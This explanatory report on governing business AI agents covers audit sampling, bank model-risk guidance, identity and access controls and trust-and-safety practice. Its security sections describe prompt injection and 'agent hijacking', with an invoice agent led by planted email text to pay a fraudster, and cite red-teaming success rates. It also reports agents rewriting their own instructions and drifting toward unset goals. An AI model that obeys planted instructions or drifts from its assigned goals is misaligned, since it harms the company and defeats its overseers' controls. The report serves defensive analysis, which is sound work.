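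Suppose an auditor draws 60 of them at random. Each has a 99.7% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 60 are correct is 0.997⁶⁰, or about 83.5%. That leaves the auditor only about a 16.5% chance of finding even one error. A larger sample raises that chance, assuming the errors are scattered at random and the rate stays the same.

| Automatic postings checked | Chance of finding at least one error |
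|---|---|
| 60 | 16.5% |
| 231 | 50% |
| 720 (60 a month for a year) | 88.5% |
| 998 | 95% |

If 5% of the postings were wrong, an auditor who checked a sample of 60 would find at least one error about 95% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is below 5%. But with 9,200 postings a month, a 5% error rate would mean 460 wrong postings. Whether the company can tolerate that many, or even 28, depends on the amounts involved and on whether the errors tend to cancel out.

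Random sampling is also a weak check on changes to the threshold. Reviewing 800 items at three minutes each takes 40 hours a month, which gives managers a reason to lower the threshold. The guide calls gradual lowering "threshold creep". If a lower threshold let the agent post another 400 items, and 5% of those were wrong, monthly errors would rise from about 28 to 48. A random sample of 60 from all 9,600 automatic postings would still miss every error about three times in four. If the auditor instead drew all 60 from the 400 added items, they would find at least one error about 95% of the time. The company can identify those items if it stores the agent's confidence scores, as Emett and colleagues recommend.

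### Why one test used to be enough

Auditors can usually test an automated control with a few items, because the program applies the same rule to every item. Suppose a software robot posts an item only if the supplier, invoice number and amount agree with the purchase order. An auditor can give it one item that agrees and others that each differ in one field, and see whether it responds correctly. Auditors also have to test the controls that prevent someone from changing the program without approval.

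The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, lets them use tests to establish a baseline for a fully automated control. In later years, they can conclude that the control still works without repeating those tests if it has not changed and the company still controls program changes, access and computer operations effectively.

That reasoning fails for an agent, because one correct match is weak evidence that the next will be correct. The agent may produce a different result when it processes the same item again. Even if the model's settings are fixed so that it always gives the same answer to the same input, next month's items will have different wording, layouts and discrepancies. An auditor can read the robot's rule in its code and see which items it covers, but nobody can yet read a comparable rule from a language model's billions of numerical parameters.

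A supplier can also change part of the system. In one of the guide's cases, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in contracts. The supplier updated the software that turned scanned pages into text, and accuracy fell. The team noticed during a quarterly check and restored the old version within 24 hours, but by then the fault could have lasted for weeks.

The older test still works for the ordinary software around the model. In the reconciliation example, the instruction to post only items above a certain score and the limit on the amount are fixed rules, so an auditor can test them once and rely on them until somebody changes them. The scores need repeated testing because they come from the model.

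Emett and colleagues suggest several ways to test an agent. A company can build a set of items with known answers, including many difficult ones, and count the agent's mistakes. It would learn more about wrong postings from 1,000 deliberately mismatched items than from 1,000 live ones, nearly all of which are correct. It can also monitor the postings for unusual patterns, have an outside party review the system, or compare the agent's output with another model's, although both models may make the same mistake.

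Emett and colleagues expect companies to redefine control failure by setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities, instead of a single pass or fail. Auditors would then treat an agent somewhat as they treat a clerk, whose work they sample because people make occasional mistakes. The comparison is limited because an agent that misreads one supplier's invoices could repeat the error on every invoice that arrives, whereas a clerk may mention the problem to a colleague or correct it the next day.

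COSO's choice to keep its framework is practical because managers of listed companies already use it to report on their controls, a duty they still have when they give a task to an agent. A separate AI framework would also divide responsibility for a process in which the agent, the ledger software and the employees all affect the same account balance. But keeping the same principles can hide how much the testing has to change. A company could show an owner, an approved threshold and a signed sample of 60 under the appropriate principles and still know very little about the error rate.

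### How banks validate models

Banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using such models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

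The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit model fits this definition well because it turns a borrower's income, debts and payment history into an estimate, such as a 2% chance of default within a year.

Validation had three main elements. Validators assessed the model's conceptual soundness by examining its theory, data and assumptions; for example, they might ask whether a model built on data from salaried borrowers suited the self-employed. They arranged ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still worked as customers, products and markets changed. They also compared the model's estimates with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should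 default. If 45 do, the bank needs to find out why and probably recalibrate the model.

The principle behind all this was "effective challenge", which *SR 11-7 in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Even a validator who understands the mathematics may lack independence if they report to the model's developer, and they lack influence if the business can ignore their objections.

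Effective challenge transfers to agents most easily. It does not require the system to produce a number, so a bank could appoint independent experts with the authority to stop an agent's release. Outcomes analysis is harder because the invoice agent produces a series of requests to other software, with no predicted default rate to compare with the results. Its owner can count wrong payments, but somebody must first establish the right answer for each invoice. Conceptual soundness is harder still to assess when a bank rents the underlying model and cannot inspect its training data. *SR 11-7 in the Age of AI* likewise argues that the principles are sound and that the problem lies in assumptions about how banks carry them out.

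### The 2026 revision and its footnote

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they apply them. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a bank should examine a model more rigorously if it affects a larger portfolio or serves a more important purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement.

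The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of a model among the main changes in the guidance. A model must now use a complex method, and the definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers neither a simple rule-based software robot nor an agent that replaces it. It still covers conventional machine-learning models, such as one that estimates the chance of default.

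According to the same footnote, a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for agents and any other system outside the guidance. SR 26-2 is not binding even for the systems it covers. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

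Banks may still struggle to tell which systems the guidance excludes, because the agencies do not define "agentic". For example, a bank might use an agent to read loan applicants' documents, enter their income into a validated credit model and send them decisions. The guidance covers the credit model but not the agent. If the agent mistakes a one-off bonus for regular salary, the model will correctly process the wrong number. A validator who tested only the credit model would miss the error, but SR 26-2 treats poor inputs and misuse as sources of model risk, so a careful validator would also ask where the income figure came from.

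OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies also plan to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

### The argument over waiting

*SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, defended the exclusion. It described the promised request as a chance to comment and denied that the agencies were retreating. That defence has weakened as the wait for the request has grown longer.

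A better argument for waiting is that guidance can stay in force for a long time. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, and detailed rules for the agents of early 2026 might also have outlived the technology they described. Banks can also start following guidance out of routine. In 2025, the OCC had to clarify that its model guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. If banks had applied a similar routine to agents, they could have spent months validating a version the developer was about to replace.

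Industry critics objected that the exclusion left many questions open. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves, and standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warns bankers not to treat the exclusion as permission to do nothing. It argues that banks are among criminals' main targets and that attackers have adopted AI faster than traditional governance has adapted.

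These criticisms are compatible with the case for waiting. A supervisor can reasonably decline to specify how often a bank should test an agent and still explain what evidence it will ask to see. Without that explanation, two banks could give similar agents the same powers, test them to very different standards, and both believe they had followed their general governance practices.

PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) that examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations by June, before the agencies had settled the matter. State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, went further. In September their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The same month, Harker argued in *Bank examiners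 already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners could use existing tools to check that these systems operate safely, even without new rules.

A group of attorneys general wanted firmer action and urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain those risks, according to six unnamed people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori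 Wilkes, 2026). *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators were looking at agents in particular, and at whether banks could recover from a serious disruption.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework that its examiners can use to evaluate AI in a bank's ordinary business. The OCC notes that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which makes the new framework more relevant to generative and agentic models. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use and data governance to testing and internal audit. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, had a person review it, and expects to revise it regularly.

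The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify each use of AI by those consequences, by how much power to act it has given the system, and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would exclude the rule-based agent altogether.

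The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the OCC's framework in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deploying an agent, a bank may write down what it is for, what it must not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC also brings back some of the model guidance in a looser form. The principles of validation and monitoring may be useful, but a bank may adapt their scope and frequency if a system gives varying answers or its supplier continually updates it.

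Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The reconciliation example shows why a bank would need both. An agent could post 99.7% of its items correctly and still send $5 million to the wrong account in one of its 28 monthly errors. The high average would then be of little use, and the bank would have done better to cap the amount the agent could send.

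The OCC comes close to COSO's position when it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI changes the credit, operational and compliance risks that banks already manage. It also does not require a bank to set a separate risk appetite for AI. But much of the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. Bankers can learn from it what an examiner might ask, but not which answers would be good enough.

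### Singapore and the United Kingdom

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and agents and would apply to all financial institutions. Each institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls in proportion to that rating, from the choice of data to monitoring and retirement of the system. Because the technology changes fast, the authority specified the assessment process and left the technical tests to each institution.

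British supervisors have relied more on existing rules. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, published principles for model risk that took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They resemble SR 11-7, but their definition of a model allows qualitative as well as numerical output. A language model that sorts customers' complaints by seriousness therefore fits the British definition more easily than either of the American ones.

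The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how British firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It pointed to existing rules that require firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a business. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund, the supervisor can question the manager responsible for that service without first deciding whether the agent is a model.

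## What do security and identity frameworks contribute to trust in agents?

Auditors and bank supervisors ask whether an organisation can show that its controls work. Security teams must also assume that somebody is trying to get around those controls. They have extended two existing sets of methods to agents. One is TRiSM, Gartner's categories of controls for AI. The other is identity and access management, which a company uses to confirm who or what is using its systems and decide what each user or program may do.

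### From Gartner's categories to groups of agents

Gartner developed TRiSM when most corporate AI consisted of predictive models for tasks such as scoring loan applicants or flagging suspicious payments. Its best-known version has four categories: explainability and model monitoring, model operations, application security, and privacy. These categories help a company decide which kinds of control to buy or build, but they don't set a test that a system must pass.

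*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) adapts Gartner's categories to systems in which several agents work together. It draws on 180 studies and adds governance to the categories, although the abstract gives the number of pillars as four and lists five. Much of the framework is also useful to a company with a single agent, but the main additions concern what happens when agents share memory and tools.

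Suppose the imaginary company from the earlier examples divides its invoice work among three agents. A reader extracts details from suppliers' emails, a matcher compares these details with purchase orders and delivery records, and a payer requests the payments. All three can read and write to a shared memory of notes on each supplier.

Explainability used to mean showing which inputs affected a model's result. A bank could tell an applicant that two missed payments had lowered their credit score, and could run the model again to confirm it. If three agents working together pay the wrong amount, the cause might be a misread email, an old note that one of them stored, or a faulty result from a tool. An investigator needs the whole sequence of messages, notes and tool results, and even then a second run might not reproduce the payment. Raza and colleagues want such systems to include a module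 that logs tool use and an interface that gives reasons for the agents' joint decisions. The log is better evidence than the stated reasons, because a model generates those as text and they may not match the actual cause.

Model operations is a company's routine for registering, testing and releasing each version of a model, monitoring its accuracy and restoring an earlier version if necessary. An agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. Raza and colleagues describe experiments in which agents kept adding notes to their own instructions. Nobody checked the notes or recorded versions of them, and the agents drifted towards goals that nobody had set. In the invoice system, one stored note that a supplier's delivery charges are always acceptable would affect every later invoice from that supplier. The company therefore has to keep versions of the memory as well as the model,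 and be able to remove a bad entry.

Application security traditionally protects a model against theft and manipulated inputs, and protects the software around it against ordinary attacks. When agents are connected, one agent's output becomes another's input. Raza and colleagues describe "prompt infection", in which malicious text spreads from agent to agent like a computer virus. For example, if one agent reads email and passes notes to another that makes payments, text planted in an email could reach the paying agent through those notes, even though that agent never opens email itself. An attacker could also steal an agent's credentials and pose as it, or take over the orchestrator, the component that assigns tasks to the other agents.

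Companies have usually protected privacy by collecting less personal data, encrypting it and limiting who can see it. Shared memory makes this harder because information easily spreads beyond the task that required it. For example, a self-employed supplier might explain a late delivery by mentioning an illness. If the agent that reads the message stores the explanation in shared memory, the agent that handles payment can see it too, and so can any agent the company connects later. Raza and colleagues cite a reported case involving AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, in which access tokens stored in memory later appeared in planning summaries or external logs.

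Governance in the older sense requires each model to have an owner, an approved purpose and an inventory entry. The three invoice agents could each meet those requirements without anyone being responsible for how they work together. Raza and colleagues give an example from ChatDev, an experimental system in which agents act as a software team. A planning error led to a faulty design, and the planner, coder and tester all approved one another's work because none had an outside source to check it against.

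Raza and colleagues class this failure as collusion. Accountants use that word for employees who conspire to defeat a separation of duties, but the ChatDev agents needed no plan or motive to repeat the same mistake. Measures against conspiracy, such as rotating staff between posts, would therefore do little here. Checking against the original purchase order would catch many such errors, provided the order comes directly from the ordering system and not from another agent's summary.

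### Two proposed scores

Raza and colleagues also propose two metrics. The Component Synergy Score measures how well agents collaborate, and Tool Utilization Efficacy measures how correctly and efficiently they use external tools. The calculations below use invented numbers and simple stand-ins for the paper's formulas. They show some of the choices that anyone designing such a score must make.

For collaboration, suppose one invoice agent hands work to another 100 times. The receiving agent accepts 92 of these handovers, and a person later finds that 80 of the 92 are correct. The agents agree in 92% of cases, but only 80% of the handovers are both accepted and correct. In the other 12 accepted handovers, the agents agreed on an error. A company that measured only agreement would have given the ChatDev team a high score for its faulty design.

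For tool use, let *N* be the number of requests the agents make, *C* the number that call the right tool with valid details, and *M* the smallest number that could have completed the same work. With *N* = 200, *C* = 180 and *M* = 150, one possible score is:

(*C*/*N*) × (*M*/*N*) = 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675

This score counts every extra request as waste, even one that might be very valuable, such as a second check of a supplier's bank account. It also gives every mistake the same weight. If one of the 180 correct requests had instead paid $4,900 to a fraudster, *C* would fall to 179 and the score to about 0.671. A company could use such a score to compare two versions of an agent on routine work, but would need a separate measure for rare, expensive failures.

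Raza and colleagues call their paper a conceptual survey and include no benchmark evaluations. It therefore gives no evidence that a system with better scores fails less often, or that a company reduces its losses by organising controls under these headings. Several of its "real-world examples" come from experiments and open-source prototypes, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often in business.

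In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) later applied TRiSM to technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in building software create later on. They took 31 kinds of debt from their earlier review of AI systems and worked out what each would become in a system of agents. Hidden dependencies between data and models, for example, can turn into failures that spread from agent to agent. The result is a classification, like Raza and colleagues' taxonomy, and teams can use it to find problems that don't clearly belong to the people responsible for models, security or privacy.

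### Identity, least privilege and delegation

Identity and access management is older than TRiSM and much more specific. A system first identifies who is making a request, then authenticates them by checking a password, key or other proof, and decides whether they are authorised to do what they ask. Three principles guide these decisions.

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access it needs for its current task. Zero trust means checking every request, wherever it comes from, whereas older corporate networks often accepted any request from inside the company. Delegation lets one party act with part of another's authority. For example, a person can let a travel app read their calendar without giving it their password or access to their email.

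The invoice agent, working alone again, could use all three. The company gives the agent its own identity, and the head of accounts payable delegates the invoice work to it. When an invoice arrives, the access system issues a token, a digital pass that the agent presents with its requests. For ten minutes, the token lets the agent read one purchase order and one supplier's file and request one payment of up to $5,000. The ordering and payment systems each check the token before responding. The log then shows that the agent made the payment under the authority of the head of accounts payable.

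Many organisations use much cruder methods, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo from 27 August 2026. People give agents the passwords they use themselves, so logs don't show whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who copies them, and leave the keys in configuration files and logs. Employees run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which gives the agents access to everything the employees can reach. Fisher and Galluzzo note that security specialists have fought these habits for decades, but the pressure to deploy agents quickly has revived them.

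Developers can already avoid much of this with existing or emerging standards. The table shows how the imaginary company might use some of the standards NIST names.

| Standard | What it does | Use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity | The payment system can distinguish the agent from other software |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens for limited access, with no need to share a password | The head of accounts payable can delegate invoices but not payroll |
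| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to a secret key | A thief who copies only the token cannot use it |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permitted action in detail | The token can allow one payment of $4,800 to one supplier |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the terms of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents | A second agent that helps with the invoice receives no more power than the first |
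| SCIM | Creates, updates and revokes identities across several systems | The company can remove a retired agent from every system at once |

Most of these standards were written for people and conventional software, and some are still in development. The Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect agents to tools, already relies on OAuth for authorisation. In September, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finalised guidance on how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

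### What NIST still wanted to know

The August post grew out of a consultation that NIST began in February with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents, and much of it consists of questions. The hardest question is how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

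The $4,800 invoice for office chairs shows why it is difficult to decide an agent's access in advance. The agent settled the invoice by searching a mailbox that its instructions did not mention. If an administrator had withheld access to the mailbox, the agent would have passed a valid invoice to a person. Access to the whole mailbox, however, would have included messages about salaries and lawsuits. The company could instead grant access when the agent needs it, and only to messages to and from that supplier. But a person or program would then have to decide whether each unexpected request is reasonable, and the company had hoped to delegate that kind of judgment.

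Booth and colleagues also ask how an organisation can determine the sensitivity of an answer that an agent produces by combining information, and whether the user is entitled to it. For example, an employee may be allowed to see a department's total salary bill and its list of staff. If the department has only one member, an agent that combines the two reveals that person's salary. Ordinary access rules would allow both requests because they apply to each record separately.

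The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This excludes much of the problem facing an online shop, which may be unable to tell whether a customer or the customer's agent has logged in. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that identity standards for consumers' agents are at an early stage and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

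*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In October, Booth followed the August post with a second on design tenets for the systems that manage agents' identities. NIST intends the project to end in a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The guide would help most with the mechanics of tokens and logs. The questions about unpredictable actions and combined data are harder to settle with examples, because the answers depend on how much each organisation trusts its agent with a given task.

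### The joint guidance of May 2026

Security agencies from five countries were more restrictive. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests that organisations consider whether they could drop or reduce a repetitive task, since that may carry less risk than automating it.

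Taken literally, this would rule out many of the uses that other frameworks try to make safe. Singapore's guidance allows an agent to make payments if the organisation has limited its powers and set suitable approval points. The agencies do not appear to allow this, although an organisation could argue that a $50 refund is low-risk. Their caution makes more sense for the defence and critical-infrastructure operators among their readers than for a shop that would lose the price of one item.

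The agencies treat AI security as part of ordinary computer security and want organisations to manage it within their existing frameworks. They also concede that mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity, with tightly limited privileges, strong authentication and continuous verification.

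In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews that access only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

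Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate power to do what they could not do themselves. In one scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on a company's devices. An insider who cannot delete the firewall's logs directly asks the agent to apply an update and clear the logs, and it does both.

The usual remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person making the request have the right to perform it. When the insider asks the update agent to delete logs, the request fails because the insider has no right to delete them, even though the agent may change files. Systems also need to repeat the check for each action. In a third scenario, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions approved at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have required fresh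 approval.

### An authorised agent under an outsider's control

Checking the requester's rights works when the requester has an identity in the system. A supplier who emails the company does not log in to its payment system. If the email contains text written to redirect the invoice agent, the request still appears to come from the head of accounts payable, who delegated the work and is entitled to have invoices paid.

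Prompt injection defeats the assumption in identity management that a program which has proved its identity will act for whoever authorised it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine their developer's trusted instructions with outside material in a single input. The model has no dependable way to keep the two apart. CAISI calls it "agent hijacking" when instructions planted in the outside material lead an agent to take harmful actions its user did not intend.

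The following table shows how the controls described above would respond to four events at the imaginary company.

| Event | What the access system finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's token from a log | The thief lacks the matching key | The payment system refuses |
| The agent requests the payroll file | The token covers only invoices | The payroll system refuses |
| A dismissed employee tells the agent to pay a friend | The employee's identity is no longer valid | The run does not start |
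| Text in a supplier's email leads the agent to pay $4,800 for chairs that never arrived | The agent, token, delegation and amount are all valid | The money leaves |

Zero trust does not change the last row. The payment system checks the request again and finds nothing wrong, because it checks only the requester's identity and permissions and has no information about why the model produced the request. A reader's comment on NIST's August post made the same point, that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

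### How often hijacking succeeds

CAISI measured the problem with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich built for testing agents. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but reads material that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI tested only the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

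The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back for testing. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and messaging system, although they were not designed for those settings.

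These percentages describe a model that is now two years old, so they are a poor guide to the agents a company would buy today. The gap between them is more informative. A buyer who saw only the first test would have concluded that roughly one attack in nine succeeds, although a determined team could raise that to four in five. Buyers could make the same mistake with any newer model if its developer tests it only against known attacks. An agent's score on a fixed test therefore deserves less weight than an auditor would give such a score for ordinary software.

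Attackers can also try more than once. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had even an independent 10% chance of success, about 93% of the attacks would have worked within 25 attempts, so some attacks must have failed almost every time while others soon worked. A security team therefore learns more from the result for each task than from the average, especially since the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files.

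CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* provides later evidence from a wider set of 13 leading models. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on these models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. In a separate contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty.

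The one-in-thirty figure comes from participants who were all trying to break the systems, and many of their attempts were probably variations on the same idea, so it doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary email will hijack a company's agent. But a fraudster can send a company many emails at almost no cost, and needs only one to work. The first contest also revealed families of attacks that often worked across different models and tasks. Having a second model check the first is therefore less reliable, because the same text may affect both. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse, so a company that switches to a cheaper model could become vulnerable to attacks its old one had resisted.

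The differences between models give buyers a reason to compare them on security as well as price and skill, but they do not justify designing a system as if the best model will never be hijacked. In November, NIST's draft taxonomy added a common vocabulary for such comparisons. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

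Least privilege still reduces the damage when an agent's identity no longer predicts its behaviour. The company has to set the agent's limits assuming that an attacker will use everything they allow. The agent's $5,000 limit applies to each payment, so a hijacked agent could make 20 fraudulent payments of $4,900 in a day and lose $98,000. A daily limit of $10,000 would stop the agent after two such payments, but it would also delay payment of genuine invoices on busy days.

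Restricting where an agent can send money is often more useful than restricting how much it can send. The payment system could accept only bank accounts already in the supplier file, and the company could leave the agent without a tool for changing that file. An outsider would then be unable to direct a payment to a new account. The remaining attackers would be existing suppliers, whom the company knows and can pursue.

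The company can also base access decisions on what the agent has read. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of prompts and data so that an access system can use it. For example, a system could let an agent delete old files in the morning but refuse the same request after the agent has opened an email from a stranger. Tracking origins would give the payment system some of the information its check lacks. A blanket rule would be useless for the invoice agent, however, because its job is to read strangers' emails, and the rule would stop every payment. The company would have to identify the actions that outside text should never influence, such as changing a bank account.

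Asking a person to approve every action has its own risks. NIST compares frequent requests from agents to an attack in which criminals send a user so many login prompts that the user eventually approves one. It also warns that an agent may ask for passwords when it requests more information from its user. One suggestion is a "flight plan", which covers a series of actions and which the user approves once at the start. For invoices, the plan could specify the supplier, the purchase order and the maximum payment before the agent opens the supplier's email, so that an instruction hidden in the email could not expand the plan.

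Fixed software could also compare each payment with the purchase order and delivery record. It would block the payment for chairs that never arrived, even though the agent had requested it. But it would also block the genuine invoice for $4,800, because only an email explained the extra $300. If the company lets the agent approve differences of up to $300, a dishonest supplier who hijacks it can gain at most $300 on each invoice for goods that did arrive. The company can multiply that by the number of invoices it receives and decide whether the agent's judgment is worth the possible loss.

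## What do agents inherit from trust-and-safety programmes?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but people can still do a lot of harm with permitted actions. Online platforms have long had this problem. A marketplace has to let sellers post listings, and some sellers will list fakes. Trust-and-safety teams therefore monitor how people use their access, and AI developers have copied much of these teams' routine to deal with customers who misuse models and agents.

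### How a platform enforces its rules

Suppose a marketplace wants to keep out counterfeit handbags. It first writes a rule for sellers and a longer internal version that tells moderators how to decide hard cases, such as a bag that the seller openly calls a replica. To find violations, it uses software that computes a short code, called a hash, from each new photograph and compares it with the hashes of photographs from listings it has already removed. A classifier, a program trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each listing is to break the rule. Buyers can also report listings that the software missed.

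The classifier would make too many mistakes by itself. If the marketplace receives 100,000 listings a week and 1% are counterfeit, a classifier that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine listings would flag 900 fakes and 1,980 genuine listings. More than two-thirds of the flagged listings would be genuine. The marketplace can automatically remove the listings with the highest scores, but it needs people to review the other flagged listings.

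Moderators may remove a single listing for a first offence, but they close the account of a seller with forty fakes, and investigators look for other accounts with the same bank details. The marketplace gives the seller a reason and a chance to appeal, ideally to somebody who did not make the original decision. Once or twice a year, it publishes how many listings and accounts it removed, how many sellers appealed and how many won.

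### From company practice to an ISO standard

Platforms developed these routines separately. *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (Tews, 2026) reports that, without common standards, organisations and agencies adopted their own, often conflicting versions. People who do this work formed the Trust & Safety Professional Association in 2020. In 2021, companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft founded the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership to agree on good practice. Its Safe Framework became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, in June 2025, through a procedure that lets ISO and IEC adopt specifications written by other organisations.

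ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025) groups a company's commitments into product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. A company should consider abuse while designing a product, decide who writes the rules, enforce them, learn from the results and explain its policies to the public. It can choose its own practices for meeting these commitments, because what works for one service may not suit another.

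The standard also describes how a company can assess itself. The assessor chooses one of three levels of assessment, based on the company's size and the product's impact, and works through discovery, identification, assessment, testing and reporting. The document is for internal use and makes no recommendations on public reporting about the commitments, so a company can complete the assessment without publishing the result.

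The ISO/IEC standard covers only public-facing services with risks from content or conduct. This includes a shopping agent that anyone can use, but not the invoice agent from the earlier examples, which only the company's staff use. The invoice agent could still do more damage than many public chatbots.

### How AI developers took over the routine

Some of the people who built platform programmes moved to AI companies. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, led trust and safety at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. Ben Nimmo, who had investigated influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) at Meta, Facebook's parent company, joined OpenAI in 2024 to do similar work. Two examples can't establish how common such moves were, but AI developers' documents show that the companies also adopted the platforms' methods.

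OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* states that the company considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones, may give reasons for its decision, and will reverse the decision if an appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The policy covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including the customers of businesses that build products on them.

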